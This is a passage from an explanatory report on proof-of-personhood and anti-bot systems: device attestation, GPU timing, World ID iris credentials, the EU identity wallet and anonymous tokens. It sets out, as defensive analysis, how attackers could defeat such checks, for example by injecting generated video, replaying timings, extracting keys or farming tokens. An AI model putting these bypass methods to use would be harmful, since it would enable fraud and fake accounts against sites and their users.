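The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that this gives sites power over software that is supposed to serve its user. A site could turn away anyone who blocks advertisements or tracking, or people with photosensitive epilepsy or poor eyesight who use add-ons to make pages safe or legible. Because a protected part of the device prepares the report, the owner cannot decide what it discloses. The proposal's defenders answered that phone apps already report such details and that the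 web should be able to do the same. The EFF finds the practice worrying in apps too.

Another objection is that attestation would limit competition among browsers. Today anyone who follows the published standards can write a browser that works with every site. Under attestation, the browser would also need approval from a trusted issuer, which OSnews expects would in practice mean Apple, Microsoft or Google. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* raises the same concern and notes that the browser makers Mozilla and Brave also criticised the plan. According to the EFF, public outrage ended the plan.

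The objection about control grows stronger as the technology improves, because a check that nobody can evade blocks all unapproved software. Even a perfect version would not have kept out bots, because an attacker could run an unmodified browser on an ordinary computer, and the agent that Google has since added to Chrome is part of the approved browser.

In April 2026 Google returned to the idea with a challenge that asks the visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) says the challenge is meant to prove that a human is present and to make automated fraud "economically unviable". Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* (2026) list it as a preview from July. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* reported that it requires Google Play services on Android phones, so it could shut out people who use versions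 of Android without Google's software. The EFF says it relies on the same kind of device attestation as the 2023 proposal and is just as bad.

For now, the new phone check adds little to an attacker's costs, because Google still offers picture and audio puzzles to anyone who cannot complete it, and a program can choose those instead.

### Timing the graphics chip

Some of the trouble over control would disappear if a site could recognise real hardware without anyone's certificate. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Rendering on Real Silicon*, try to do this by measuring how long a visitor's graphics chip (GPU) takes to draw pictures. Their web page gives the chip a fixed drawing task and reads back the finished pixels after each frame, so the clock stops only when the chip has finished drawing. The measurement takes less than a second and requires no action from the visitor.

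A program on a server without a graphics chip has to imitate one with its main processor, which is slow. In the experiment, such programs took 26.3 milliseconds per frame over 273 sessions, while people's computers took 5.1 over only 26 sessions, on 13 different GPUs. The second sample is small, but a fivefold gap is large enough to detect.

A program that runs on a real GPU is harder to recognise. Noever and McKee compared people with automated headless browsers, which have no visible window, on Intel graphics chips and with the same browser engine. The headless browsers were somewhat slower, at 8.3 milliseconds per frame compared with 5.8, and their timing was less regular. Their jitter, the average size of the change in frame time from one frame to the next, was 0.91 milliseconds, compared with 0.35 for people's computers.

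Noever and McKee think that drawing to a real screen evens out the timing because the screen refreshes at a steady rate. If so, the test only detects that the browser has no visible window, and an agent working in an ordinary browser window on its owner's laptop would produce the same timing as the owner. They did not test that case, which matters most now that agents run inside everyday browsers. Their 20 headless sessions also came from only two GPUs, so quirks of those machines may explain part of the difference.

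Another weakness of the method is that the visitor's own browser measures and reports the times without a signature from the hardware, which a security key would provide. An attacker who controls the browser can record the times from one real laptop and send them from a thousand servers. This weakens Noever and McKee's argument that software can fake a GPU's name but not the timing of a chip the attacker does not have.

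The researchers recommend render timing as one signal among several, and it would stop many simple bots. Of 207 uninvited requests that reached their test server in 12 hours, 86% were automated, and none reached the drawing task. But most of these were scanning for passwords and configuration files, whereas a bot trying to open an account has to load the sign-up page.

### What a device costs an attacker

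Signed attestations have a real advantage over all the tests of behaviour. No improvement in AI models lets one phone become two, so a site that limits the number of accounts per device forces an attacker to buy more devices. If a device costs P, lasts L years and can open a accounts per year on the site, the hardware cost of each account is

P / (a × L).

Suppose a phone costs $100, lasts two years and is then worth nothing. The cost per account depends almost entirely on how many accounts the site allows per phone.

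| Limit per device | Accounts in two years | Hardware cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| None, at one pass every five seconds | 12.6 million | Less than a thousandth of a cent |
| One new account a day | 730 | 14 cents |
| One new account a month | 24 | $4.17 |
| One account ever | 1 | $100 |

Without a limit, the phone is more than a hundred times cheaper than human CAPTCHA solvers, who charge a dollar per thousand, but a limit of one account a month makes it about 4,000 times more expensive than they are. Requiring proof of a device therefore achieves little unless someone also counts how often each device passes.

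Cloudflare's shared attestation keys prevent that counting because they make all the devices in a batch look the same. Giving each device its own visible number would make counting possible but would also let sites track its owner across the web. As a compromise, whoever checks the device could do the counting and issue a limited number of anonymous tokens.

Even with a limit on accounts per phone, an attacker's cost depends on how long they can wait and how many sites they target. If each phone can open one account a month, an attacker who wants a thousand votes tomorrow needs a thousand phones, for $100,000, while one who can wait two years needs 42, for $4,200. If those 42 phones open accounts at the same rate on 50 sites, the cost falls from $4.17 to about 8 cents per account. A site can raise the cost by blocking phones whose accounts misbehave. If it blocks each phone after three accounts,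 an attacker who targets only that site pays $33 per account.

Honest visitors who already own a phone pay nothing extra. Those who don't would have to spend $100 to open their first account, while the attacker in the monthly example pays $4.17 per account. The limit is per device rather than per person, so a family with four phones and two tablets can cast six votes in a poll.

### What better AI still changes

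AI progress cannot reduce the number of phones an attacker needs, but it can increase what the attacker earns from each one. A fake account used to be worth little unless someone wrote its posts and answered its messages. A language model can now do this for thousands of accounts at once. A price of $4 per account may have deterred a spammer but be too low to deter a fraudster whose programs hold long, convincing conversations with victims. A site may therefore have to tighten its limits as models improve, even though the attestation is still as hard to forge.

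Agents that run on their owners' devices are a different problem, because nobody has to buy extra hardware. A token that the device obtains in the background, like Apple's, is no evidence of whether a person or an agent is operating the browser. A limit per device still helps a forum worried about mass sign-ups, since each owner can open at most a few accounts, but it doesn't protect a survey company that wants people's own opinions.

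Requiring a touch, a fingerprint or a scan makes the owner take part, though perhaps without much attention. Gummadi and colleagues decided against asking users to confirm each message, partly because people who see many prompts get used to clicking "OK". An owner whose agent asks for a fingerprint ten times a day will probably get used to approving the requests too.

AI can also help attackers look for flaws in the hardware or the software that controls it. Whalen and colleagues say that the secret in a security key resists tampering and that extracting it takes manual work on the device, but this describes present methods. An attacker who extracted a shared attestation key could sign challenges in software, without a device or a touch, and the hardware cost per account would drop to almost nothing. Cloudflare could revoke the key once it noticed, but this would also shut out the honest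 owners of the other 100,000 or more devices in the batch, who would have to go back to puzzles or buy new security keys.

The more code that has to be free of errors, the more exposed a system is. Gummadi and colleagues found that a standard installation would have required them to trust more than 5 million lines of code, mostly hardware drivers. They cut this to about 30,000 lines, including fewer than 500 for the attester itself. Models that are good at reading code make it easier to search all of those lines for mistakes, and manufacturers can run the same search before they sell a device.

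## World ID: iris scans and remote face checks

World ID is a personhood credential based on iris scans and meant to count people instead of devices. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project, formerly called Worldcoin. A company called Tools for Humanity does most of the development. By April 2026, 17.9 million people had enrolled, about 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

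### From an eye to a credential

Applicants go in person to an Orb, a camera about the size of a football. The Orb must first confirm that it is facing a living person, not a photograph or a model eye. It photographs the face and eyes and computes an iris code, according to Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025). The code is a string of ones and zeros that describes the texture of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. Two pictures of the same eye rarely give identical codes, because the light changes or the eyelid covers a different part, but most of the bits agree. The codes of two different eyes agree on only about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would.

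World's system then compares the new code with those of everyone who enrolled earlier. If one of them is too similar, the applicant has probably enrolled before and gets no second credential. Otherwise, the applicant's phone receives a World ID. According to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025), the system can compare up to 50 million pairs of codes per second. At that rate, checking a newcomer against 18 million people takes less than half a second.

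The phone stores a secret number. World's list of members contains a different number, called the identity commitment, which is calculated from the secret one. Worldcoin's *Zero Knowledge Proofs* compares the identity commitment to a public key.

### Proving membership without a name

In World's system, a visitor's phone gives the website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the visitor's identity commitment is in the list and reveals nothing else. The phone computes a new proof for each visit. If websites instead asked for the commitments and looked them up, two websites could link the accounts of the same person.

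A small example shows how such a proof is possible. A member's secret is 7, and the public number is the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. Since 2⁷ = 128, the public number is 13. Anyone can work back from 13 to 7 here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

To prove knowledge of the secret, the member picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. The site replies with a random challenge, say 3. The member answers with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, reduced to 4 because the remainders repeat every eleven powers. The site then checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder, which is 16 in this case.

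The answer does not reveal the 7, because the random 5 disguises it. The site could have made up the same record alone by choosing the 3 and the 4 first and calculating the 9 from them, so the record gives the site no new information. An impostor can use that trick only by guessing the challenge in advance, which works one time in eleven in this example and practically never with large numbers.

World's proofs cover a longer statement, that the phone holds a secret whose commitment is on the list. So that a proof doesn't have to process the whole list, software hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single number is left. With 18 million members, this takes 25 rounds. Twenty-five intermediate hashes are then enough to show that a commitment is on the list, and the zero-knowledge proof shows that the phone has them without revealing them.

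If the phone sent only a proof of membership, one member could use valid proofs to open a thousand accounts. The phone therefore also sends a nullifier, a code derived from the credential and the action, such as voting in a particular poll. According to Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking*, a person who repeats an action always produces the same nullifier, but a different action, such as voting in another poll, produces a different one. The poll rejects any nullifier it has already received. The nullifier does not identify the voter.

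If a nullifier were only a hash of the phone's secret and the action's name, a thief who obtained the secret could work out everything its owner had done with it. An owner who replaced a stolen secret would also get new nullifiers and could vote again. World's 2026 version, which allows members to replace their keys, computes nullifiers with the help of several servers, according to its code on Docs.rs, a documentation site for programmers. The phone disguises its input, the servers combine the disguised input with their own secret keys, and the phone removes the disguise from the result. The servers never see the original input, and nobody can compute a nullifier without them.

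The same code uses a proof system called Groth16. Its proofs would hide the secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. But if a person or an AI system solved certain problems about elliptic curves that are now hard, an attacker could prove membership without being on the list.

### Why uniqueness gets harder with size

World compares each newcomer with everybody already enrolled, so a single chance resemblance is enough to get an honest person turned away. If f is the probability that the system wrongly matches two different people and N is the number enrolled, a newcomer's chance of a false match is

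1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is close to f × N as long as that product is small. With 18 million people enrolled and an f of one in a billion, it is 1.8%, or 18,000 of the next million applicants.

| False matches per comparison (f) | 18 million enrolled | 1 billion enrolled | 8 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.8% | 63% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.02% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.08% |

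An error rate low enough for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, is far too high for a register of the whole world, which has to tell every person apart from every other. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people, which is also why a group of only 23 people is likely to include a shared birthday. At one false match per billion comparisons, a group of about 37,000 people would more likely than not contain a pair that the system could not tell apart.

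World can reduce false matches by requiring two codes to be more alike to count as the same eye. Suppose that comparing two different eyes is like tossing 250 coins, and that a match means at most 80 of the 250 bits differ. A false match would then occur once in about 157 million comparisons, and with 18 million people enrolled, 11% of newcomers would falsely match someone. Lowering the limit to 75 bits would make false matches nearly 60 times rarer and reduce that share to 0.2%.

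With the stricter limit, the system more often makes the opposite error of failing to recognise someone who has already enrolled. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* mentions studies suggesting that alcohol may cause such failures by dilating the pupil, and adds that eye disorders may make iris recognition less accurate. In a check for duplicates, this error gives the same person a second World ID, whereas on a door lock it would inconvenience the owner. People can also try to cause the error, for example by squinting.

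Requiring both eyes to match before calling somebody a duplicate makes false matches much rarer. If false matches in the two eyes are independent, a false match rate f of one in a billion falls to one in a billion billion. But a returning person can then get a second credential if the system misreads either eye. If it misreads each eye 1% of the time, the chance of a second credential per visit rises from 1% to about 2%.

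To wrongly reject fewer than one newcomer in a thousand with 8 billion people enrolled, World would need an f below one in 8 trillion. A rate that low is hard to verify. The database is easily big enough, since four million people provide about 8 trillion pairs, but a match between two codes may come from two similar people or from one person who enrolled twice. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who the people are, and World designed the system to work without that information.

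### Who controls the camera

To fool an Orb, an attacker has to bring a physical object to a device that belongs to someone else. Generative AI can design any number of realistic iris patterns, but the attacker still has to turn each one into something like a printed contact lens, wear it and pass as a living person. Even if the lenses worked every time, the duplicate check requires a new pattern for each account. At ten minutes per visit, a thousand accounts would take 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Staff at the site might also recognize an attacker who keeps coming back.

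In a remote check, a bank or dating service asks the applicant to take a selfie or a short video. Software then runs a liveness check, which is meant to establish that the face belongs to a person who is present now. Because the camera belongs to the applicant, an attacker can bypass it and feed generated video into the app as though it were camera footage, which security engineers call an injection attack. The attacker needs no mask or screen to hold up to the camera, and can run a thousand attempts at once.

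Such an attack gets cheaper as generators improve. At five cents an attempt, an account costs $5 on average if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and 25 cents if one in five does.

The service can make the task harder by asking the applicant to turn their head, or by flashing colours on the phone's screen and looking for their reflection on the skin. A fast enough generator can fake both. The check then depends on a detector telling generated video from real video, and the highest AUC the detector can reach falls towards 0.5 as the two become more alike. A large industry is already training generators to imitate real video for films and video calls. The detector's makers can still catch fakes for a time by finding a flaw in the latest generator's output, but an attacker who can query the detector can train a generator to evade it.

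World offers both iris scans and remote face checks. Its Selfie Check uses face biometrics and a liveness test "for specific use cases", according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Computerworld's *World ID expands its proof of human vision for the AI era* (2026) reported that a World engineer conceded that Selfie Check is less robust than the Orb.

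One response to injected video is an attested camera, in which a chip beside the sensor signs each picture as it is taken. Software cannot then insert frames without a valid signature. The attacker has to mount a physical attack, either extracting the chip's key or placing a high-quality screen in front of the lens. A depth sensor can detect a flat screen. Security then depends on protecting hardware rather than spotting fakes, which brings all the difficulties of device attestation, including who approves the devices. An attested camera also gives weaker protection than an Orb, because the attacker can work on the phone undisturbed at home for months.

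The Orb is a camera of this kind, and World uses its signed pictures in later checks. In Zoom meetings, a feature called Deep Face compares a participant's signed Orb picture, a selfie from their device and the meeting video, according to SecurityBrief. If they match, a badge appears beside the participant.

This check is much stronger against impostors than looking for signs of generated video. Suppose a fraudster joins a call with a perfect imitation of a finance director's face. The fraudster's own Orb picture shows a different face, and the director's signed picture is on the director's phone. The fraudster would need that phone's credential, however good the imitation is.

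The badge is weaker evidence that a person is present. An enrolled employee could send a generated likeness of themselves to the meeting. The likeness would match their Orb picture, and the only safeguard would be the selfie step, which happens on a phone the employee controls. Matching a face to an Orb picture shows only that it is the face of the person who enrolled. The name has to come from elsewhere, such as the employer's records, although Roberts (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, writes that the badge also signals that participants are who they claim to be.

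### Splitting and deleting the iris data

Unlike a password, an iris cannot be changed after a leak. World's main answer is that no single organisation holds the iris codes. Separate organisations hold pieces of each code for the duplicate check, and no piece reveals anything on its own. According to Tools for Humanity's *User Terms And Conditions*, the Orb sends the pictures, the iris code and its shares to the user's phone in encrypted form, then permanently deletes them.

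To split a 7 among three servers this way, the system gives two of them random digits, say 4 and 8, and gives the third the digit that makes the total end in 7, in this case 5. Any one or two servers hold only random digits. The servers can still calculate with numbers they cannot read. If each adds its piece of one number to its piece of another, the results are pieces of the sum. Counting the bits on which two iris codes differ relies on the same idea, but the servers must also exchange disguised messages. The 2025 version also keeps the servers from learning how similar two codes are, according to Crowdfund Insider.

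Someone with too few pieces has no information about the code, so the protection does not depend on a difficult mathematical problem, and no improvement in AI would help them decipher it. The remaining danger is that enough of the organisations pool their pieces, or that someone breaks into enough of them. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that Nethermind, a blockchain company, runs the system with the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean university KAIST and a research centre at UC Berkeley, and that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation operates a server. The security firm Least Authority audited two versions of the software in 2024, and the second raised the number of servers from two to three, according to its *World* (2024).

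The system must keep some trace of each iris after the pictures are deleted, or it could not recognise a person on a second visit. Someone with a good picture of your eye, such as a border agency, could therefore learn whether you have enrolled if they could make the operators run a search. Splitting the codes keeps the data unreadable but does not prevent this, because the system is built to check whether an iris is already enrolled.

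It also conflicts with the right to have one's data deleted. If World erases a member's iris code, that person can enrol again. World could cancel the old credential when it erases the code, so that nobody holds two at once, but the new credential would give new nullifiers, and a site that had already counted the person's vote would accept another. A waiting period before re-enrolment would limit repeat voting but not prevent it.

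In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data there, after complaints that included the scanning of minors. In December 2024 the Bavarian authority, which supervises World in the European Union, ordered it to provide a deletion procedure that complied with European law. World appealed, arguing that its split codes are anonymous, since the law's deletion rules don't cover anonymous data. The argument depends on whether a court considers data anonymous when nobody can read it but it can still be used to pick out one person from millions.

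Deletion is also hard to demonstrate. An auditor can confirm that a particular server no longer has a file, but nobody can prove that no copy exists. The Worldcoin Foundation announced in May 2024 that it had moved to split codes and deleted the old ones. A year later, a Kenyan court ordered World to erase the biometric data it had collected in Kenya, and members of parliament then demanded proof, as Biometric Update reported.

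### False people, sold accounts and people left out

According to Roberts, Tiago Sada, chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, responds to concerns about trust by saying that everything is open source and auditable. Experts can check the published code for mistakes, but someone standing in front of an Orb cannot tell from the published code whether that particular device is running it.

A corrupted Orb would be especially damaging because the duplicate check cannot detect invented people. It looks for codes that resemble earlier ones, and a random string of bits resembles none of them. An attacker who extracted an Orb's signing key could therefore submit random codes that would each pass as a new person. At one a minute, that is 1,440 false people a day. Sites could not identify them afterwards, because the proofs hide which credential a visitor used. World would have to notice the unusual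 number of enrolments and cancel everything that Orb had signed, including honest people's credentials. INSS's *The Orb's Eye* lists compromised Orbs among the system's national security risks and warns of "bot armies" with falsified World IDs.

Paying real people to enrol is usually easier than fooling the Orb. World gives its own cryptocurrency to people who enrol, so some may come for the money and have no use for the credential. DL News reported that hustlers had gamed Orb sites by exploiting homeless people. A buyer who later takes over the phone or account has a genuine credential based on a real person's eye, so neither a better Orb nor a lower false-match rate would reveal the sale.

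World's defence is Face Auth, which compares a new selfie with the signed Orb picture to check that the rightful owner is using the World ID. This stops a careless buyer, but a prepared one could film the seller for a few minutes during the sale and later generate whatever selfie the app requests, on a phone the buyer now owns. The Orb protects enrolment from generated faces, but keeping the credential with its owner depends on a remote check that gets weaker as generators improve. If World can restore an account to the person whose eyes match, the seller could also report the credential lost and reclaim it, which lowers the price a buyer would pay.

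Some people cannot enrol, for example because disease or injury has damaged both irises, and others live too far from an Orb or do not want a company to scan their eyes. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* notes long-standing criticism that cryptography alone cannot remove the risks of a global identity system built on irises. Low enrolment is a more immediate obstacle for most websites. Fewer than one person in 300 in the United States and Canada has a World ID, so a shop there that required one would lose almost all its customers. A site can offer World ID as one option among several, but attackers will then choose whichever is easiest to fake.

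### Banks and delegated proofs

On 18 October 2026 World launched a version of World ID for banks and other financial firms, its first product for a particular industry. It combines the World ID app, the Zoom feature and World ID for Agents (Abrams, 2026, *World launches World ID suite for banks*). World named the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among its design partners but did not identify any bank that uses the suite. According to Roberts, the firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees, who will therefore not have to make the journey that deters other people.

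Banks generally have to know their customers' names, which an anonymous proof that someone is a unique human does not provide. But a bank could record a customer's nullifier when the account is opened, then require a proof with the same nullifier before approving a large transfer. A criminal with the customer's password and a convincing copy of their voice would fail unless they also controlled the customer's World ID.

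World ID for Agents, also called AgentKit, lets members delegate their proofs to an AI agent, which presents them to a website. World released a test version with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in March 2026. The companies call these programs "human-backed agents", according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*. A site can link several agents to the same person and limit their combined use, according to bitbank's *World、AIエージェント向け本人確認ツール「AgentKit」を発表*. For example, a concert site could limit each person to two tickets, however many agents they use.

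That limit would hold even if agents behaved exactly like people, because it applies to each enrolled human, whether the human or an agent does the clicking. It suits a ticket seller, which mainly wants to stop one buyer from taking every seat. But a delegated proof does not show that the owner knew about or agreed to a particular purchase. A bank that accepts one for a payment still has to find out what the customer allowed the agent to do. The proof would also be valid if a fraudster had tricked the agent into paying the wrong account.

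## The EU identity wallet and anonymous tokens: vouching for a person

World had to scan irises because it started without a list of people. Governments already keep such lists for birth registration, passports and identity cards. A state could therefore confirm to a website that a visitor is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues, in a paper published in August 2024 and revised in January 2025, call a credential that does this a personhood credential, whoever issues it.

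### One credential per person and issuer

Their definition requires an issuer to give each eligible person only one credential. The issuer therefore has to check at enrolment for an earlier one, and holders have to renew theirs periodically so that stolen or sold credentials stop working. Use must also be unlinkable. The holder appears on each site under a pseudonym used only there, and neither the issuer nor the sites can connect the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. A site can still ban a pseudonym, and the person behind it cannot use the same credential to return under a new one. Estonia's identity card does not qualify, because it shows which citizen is signing.

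The limit applies to each issuer separately, so someone with credentials from a government, a bank and World could open three accounts on a forum that accepts all three. Adler and colleagues still favour several issuers, because people can then choose whom to trust and no single institution controls the system. But somebody has to vouch for people, because a Sybil attack is always possible without some central authority, as Porcelli recounts John Douceur showing in 2002.

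Adler and colleagues expect such credentials to outlast progress in AI because software cannot appear in an issuer's office or produce a signature without the issuer's secret key. If a country lets residents activate the credential from home after a video call, the protection is weaker because a remote face check replaces the office visit. The limit of one credential per person also restricts scale, since someone who runs ten thousand agents must share one credential among them.

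### A state credential on every phone

The European Union plans to put a suitable credential on its residents' phones. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer at least one free digital identity wallet. The wallet is an app built around the person identification data (PID), a record that the state signs and that must be unique within the country. The app can also hold documents such as a driving licence or a disability certificate.

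The roll-out is late. The deadline is 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Gatis Ozols, the Latvian official responsible for digital transformation, says practically no country will meet the deadline and expects the wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2 December 2026). The European Commission has not finished the rules for certifying wallets. Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January with about 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026).

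Even a finished wallet would not suit an ordinary website that only needs to check whether its visitors are people. If the wallet shows the same signed record to two sites, they can tell that they have the same visitor, even if the record reveals no name. The law also allows only registered organisations to request anything from a wallet, so a gardening forum would have to register with the authorities before it could check that its members are people.

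### One refill and one visit

Porcelli's Clear Human Web avoids both obstacles by placing one registered organisation, the issuer, between the wallet and the websites. The proposal is by an independent researcher, and nobody has deployed it. Suppose a resident called Marta uses it.

Once per epoch, which might be a week, Marta's browser requests a refill of tokens from the issuer. The issuer requests the PID from her wallet without her name, birth date or any other attribute, along with a pseudonym that the wallet creates for this issuer alone. The wallet returns the signed record and a proof that her phone holds the matching key. The issuer checks that the state's signature is genuine and that the record has neither expired nor been revoked. It then signs k numbers that her browser has chosen at random and disguised. The browser removes the disguise and stores the k signed numbers as tokens.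 The issuer keeps only the pseudonym and a count of the refills made under it.

When Marta opens a news site, a program in front of the site, called the gate, replies with a list of issuers it accepts. Her browser sends back a token. The gate checks the issuer's signature with a public key it has already downloaded, confirms that nobody has used the token there before, and opens a session that lets her read at a limited speed without using more tokens. Neither the wallet nor the issuer takes part in the visit.

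The messages between browser and gate follow Privacy Pass, an internet standard that Cloudflare and Apple already use for tokens certifying that a puzzle was solved or a device is genuine. Porcelli adds an issuer that vouches for a person. In a similar procedure for the site's publisher, the issuer signs the site's address without seeing it, and the gate shows the result as a badge. Neither the badge nor the token shows who wrote a page or who is reading it. Porcelli deliberately allows Marta to let a program use her tokens. A site can separately admit search engines and other crawlers that sign their requests.

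A dishonest issuer could sign Marta's tokens with a special key and recognise her by it later, so her browser accepts only the key on a public list. The issuer could also compare times with a site. If one person fetches tokens at 9:00:00 and a visitor arrives at the site at 9:00:02, they are probably the same person, so the browser fetches tokens in advance. A dishonest site can spend the token Marta has just given it at another site, which would count against her quota there. Tying each token to one site would prevent that, but her browser would have to fetch a token the first time she visited each site, and the issuer would learn the time of every such visit.

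### Signing a number without seeing it

The disguise is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed for anonymous payments in the early 1980s. Porcelli's scheme uses a version based on RSA, a signature method where every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a number N. The issuer publishes N and an exponent e, and keeps another exponent d secret. Raising a number to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original number, so only the holder of d can sign, but anyone can use e to check the signature.

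As an example with small numbers, let N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose Marta's browser needs a signature on the number 4.

1. The browser picks a random blinding factor, 2, and calculates 4 × 2³ = 32. It sends 32 to the issuer.
2. The issuer calculates 32⁷, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33, and returns 32.
3. The browser removes the blinding factor. Dividing by 2 here means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves 1. The result is 32 × 17 = 544, which leaves 16.
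4. The token is the pair 4 and 16. A gate checks it by calculating 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4.

The unblinding works because the issuer raised both parts of 4 × 2³ to the seventh power. Raising 2 to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives back 2, so the issuer returned 4⁷ × 2. Dividing by 2 leaves 4⁷, which is the issuer's ordinary signature on 4.

The issuer saw only the number 32. If the browser had wanted a signature on 5 and had picked 7 as its blinding factor, it would also have sent 32, because 7³ leaves 13 when divided by 33, and 5 × 13 = 65 leaves 32. Each of the 20 numbers below 33 that share no factor with 33 has exactly one blinding factor that turns it into 32. When the token with the number 4 is presented at a gate, the issuer therefore cannot connect it with the 32 it signed.

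Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and sign a scrambled form of the random number. Without the scrambling, Marta could make extra tokens from the ones she has. Squaring 16, her signature on 4, gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. That is a valid signature on 16, the square of 4. She would then have two tokens after being issued only one, and could exceed the limit k.

### How many visitors one person can be

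Let N(p, s, e) be the number of separate visitors that a person p can be on a site s during an epoch e. (N and e have nothing to do with the RSA numbers here.) If the site accepts several issuers, and issuer i gives each pseudonym kᵢ tokens per epoch, Porcelli's bound is

N(p, s, e) ≤ Σ kᵢ,

where the sum runs over the issuers that the site accepts. With three issuers whose limits are 20, 20 and 10, nobody can be more than 50 visitors on that site in one epoch. The reason is simple: each session uses up a token that the gate has not seen before, and tokens expire with the key that signed them.

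The bound holds only if every issuer the site accepts is honest and each person enrols with an issuer under a single pseudonym. An issuer that signs without checking wallets can let in any number of machines until the site stops accepting its key.

Today's wallets do not ensure this second condition. A user can hold several pseudonyms at the same issuer and delete them. Someone who has used 20 tokens can delete the pseudonym, create another and present the PID again for 20 more. If each round takes ten seconds, that person collects 7,200 tokens an hour. The specifications do not tie the pseudonym to the PID shown with it, and a person can also install more than one wallet. The issuer could enforce the limit by recognising the PID from earlier refills, but this relies on the traceability that the scheme is meant to avoid. It would also stop working if wallets held many copies of the PID and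 showed each only once. The EU's technical documents still list a limit on pseudonyms as a requirement and call it necessary in the long run, but the current design does not support it.

Until that changes, a token shows that some person vouched for a visitor but does not stop the same person from vouching for thousands of visitors. Tokens can therefore keep out programs with no person behind them, but they are not sufficient for a vote.

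Even if a wallet enforced one pseudonym, it would still be hard to choose k, the number of tokens each person gets per week. A browser that uses each token only once needs a new one for every session, so someone who opens 30 sites a day needs 210 a week. That person could instead use all 210 to vote 210 times in one poll. An issuer that set k at 1 would make the poll fair, but its users could open only one site a week.

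Porcelli's long-term solution is to drop the tokens. The phone would prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid PID and would derive a code from the PID, the site and the epoch, much like World's nullifiers. Each site would then count Marta as one visitor, however many sites she opened, and could refuse her code for the rest of the epoch without learning who she is. With tokens, a site that catches a spammer cannot report them to the issuer, which never sees visits, or recognise them when they return with another token. The current scheme therefore does not meet Adler and colleagues' definition, under which a banned user stays out.

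A method called Longfellow can already prove that someone holds a wallet credential in under a second on a phone, and the state that signed the credential does not have to change anything. However, the published version of Longfellow reveals at least one attribute, the EU's specifications for such proofs do not cover pseudonyms, and the proofs are not switched on in the EU's model wallet app.

### Vouching without an identity document

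Cloudflare and the makers of the Firefox, Chrome and Edge browsers are working on a similar system that does not need a state. They announced it on 22 June 2026 under the name Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) and plan to submit the protocol for standardisation. According to *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* (Tarre, 2026), a website that already has a relationship with a user would issue anonymous tokens, which the browser could present to other sites. Mozilla says the system would help people who browse in a private window or through a VPN and keep running into registration walls and CAPTCHAs because sites suspect them of being bots.

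In PACT, an anchor is an organisation that vouches for a visitor, and a moderator is one that decides how much the visitor may do. The moderator would often be the website itself, according to CyberInsider. The site would not learn which anchor vouched for the visitor. It could still raise or lower the visitor's limits over time through "Anonymous Credit Tokens", which record how far the site trusts the visitor without letting it track their activity. A spammer could therefore lose privileges, which is not possible in the current version of the Clear Human Web.

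Porcelli objects to the anchors because an account, a subscription or a phone number costs an attacker no more than it costs an honest user. Someone who buys a hundred phone numbers has a hundred anchors, while a state should not give anyone a hundred identities. Such anchors may be good enough for a site that wants to slow down automated abuse, and far more people have a phone number than a working EU wallet, but they cannot support one vote per person.

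The two approaches may converge. MoLE, the set of draft protocols behind PACT, lets a phone prove that it holds a valid digital identity document from an accepted list of issuers. Porcelli points out a flaw in the July 2026 draft, which derives the nullifier from the credential and the epoch but not from the site. If Marta gave the same nullifier to a newspaper and a health forum, the two sites could tell that they shared a visitor. If the sites instead refused any nullifier that one of them had already accepted, she could use only one of them per epoch. Deriving the nullifier from the site's address as well would fix this, and MoLE's designers can still make that change while it is a draft.

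*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (2026), by Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, gives personhood credentials a formal treatment. Porcelli lists it, along with the work of Adler and colleagues, as a design that has not been deployed. Formal definitions are useful because "unlinkable" can mean several things. A proof has to specify who may pool records with whom and what each of them sees. Even when the signatures don't identify Marta, the timing of her refill or her network address can reveal who she is.

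### AI finds weaknesses in the cryptography

Adler and colleagues based their confidence partly on the claim that AI systems cannot get past state-of-the-art cryptography. That claim became much less secure in December 2026. According to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. They have not named any algorithm and are withholding their methods.

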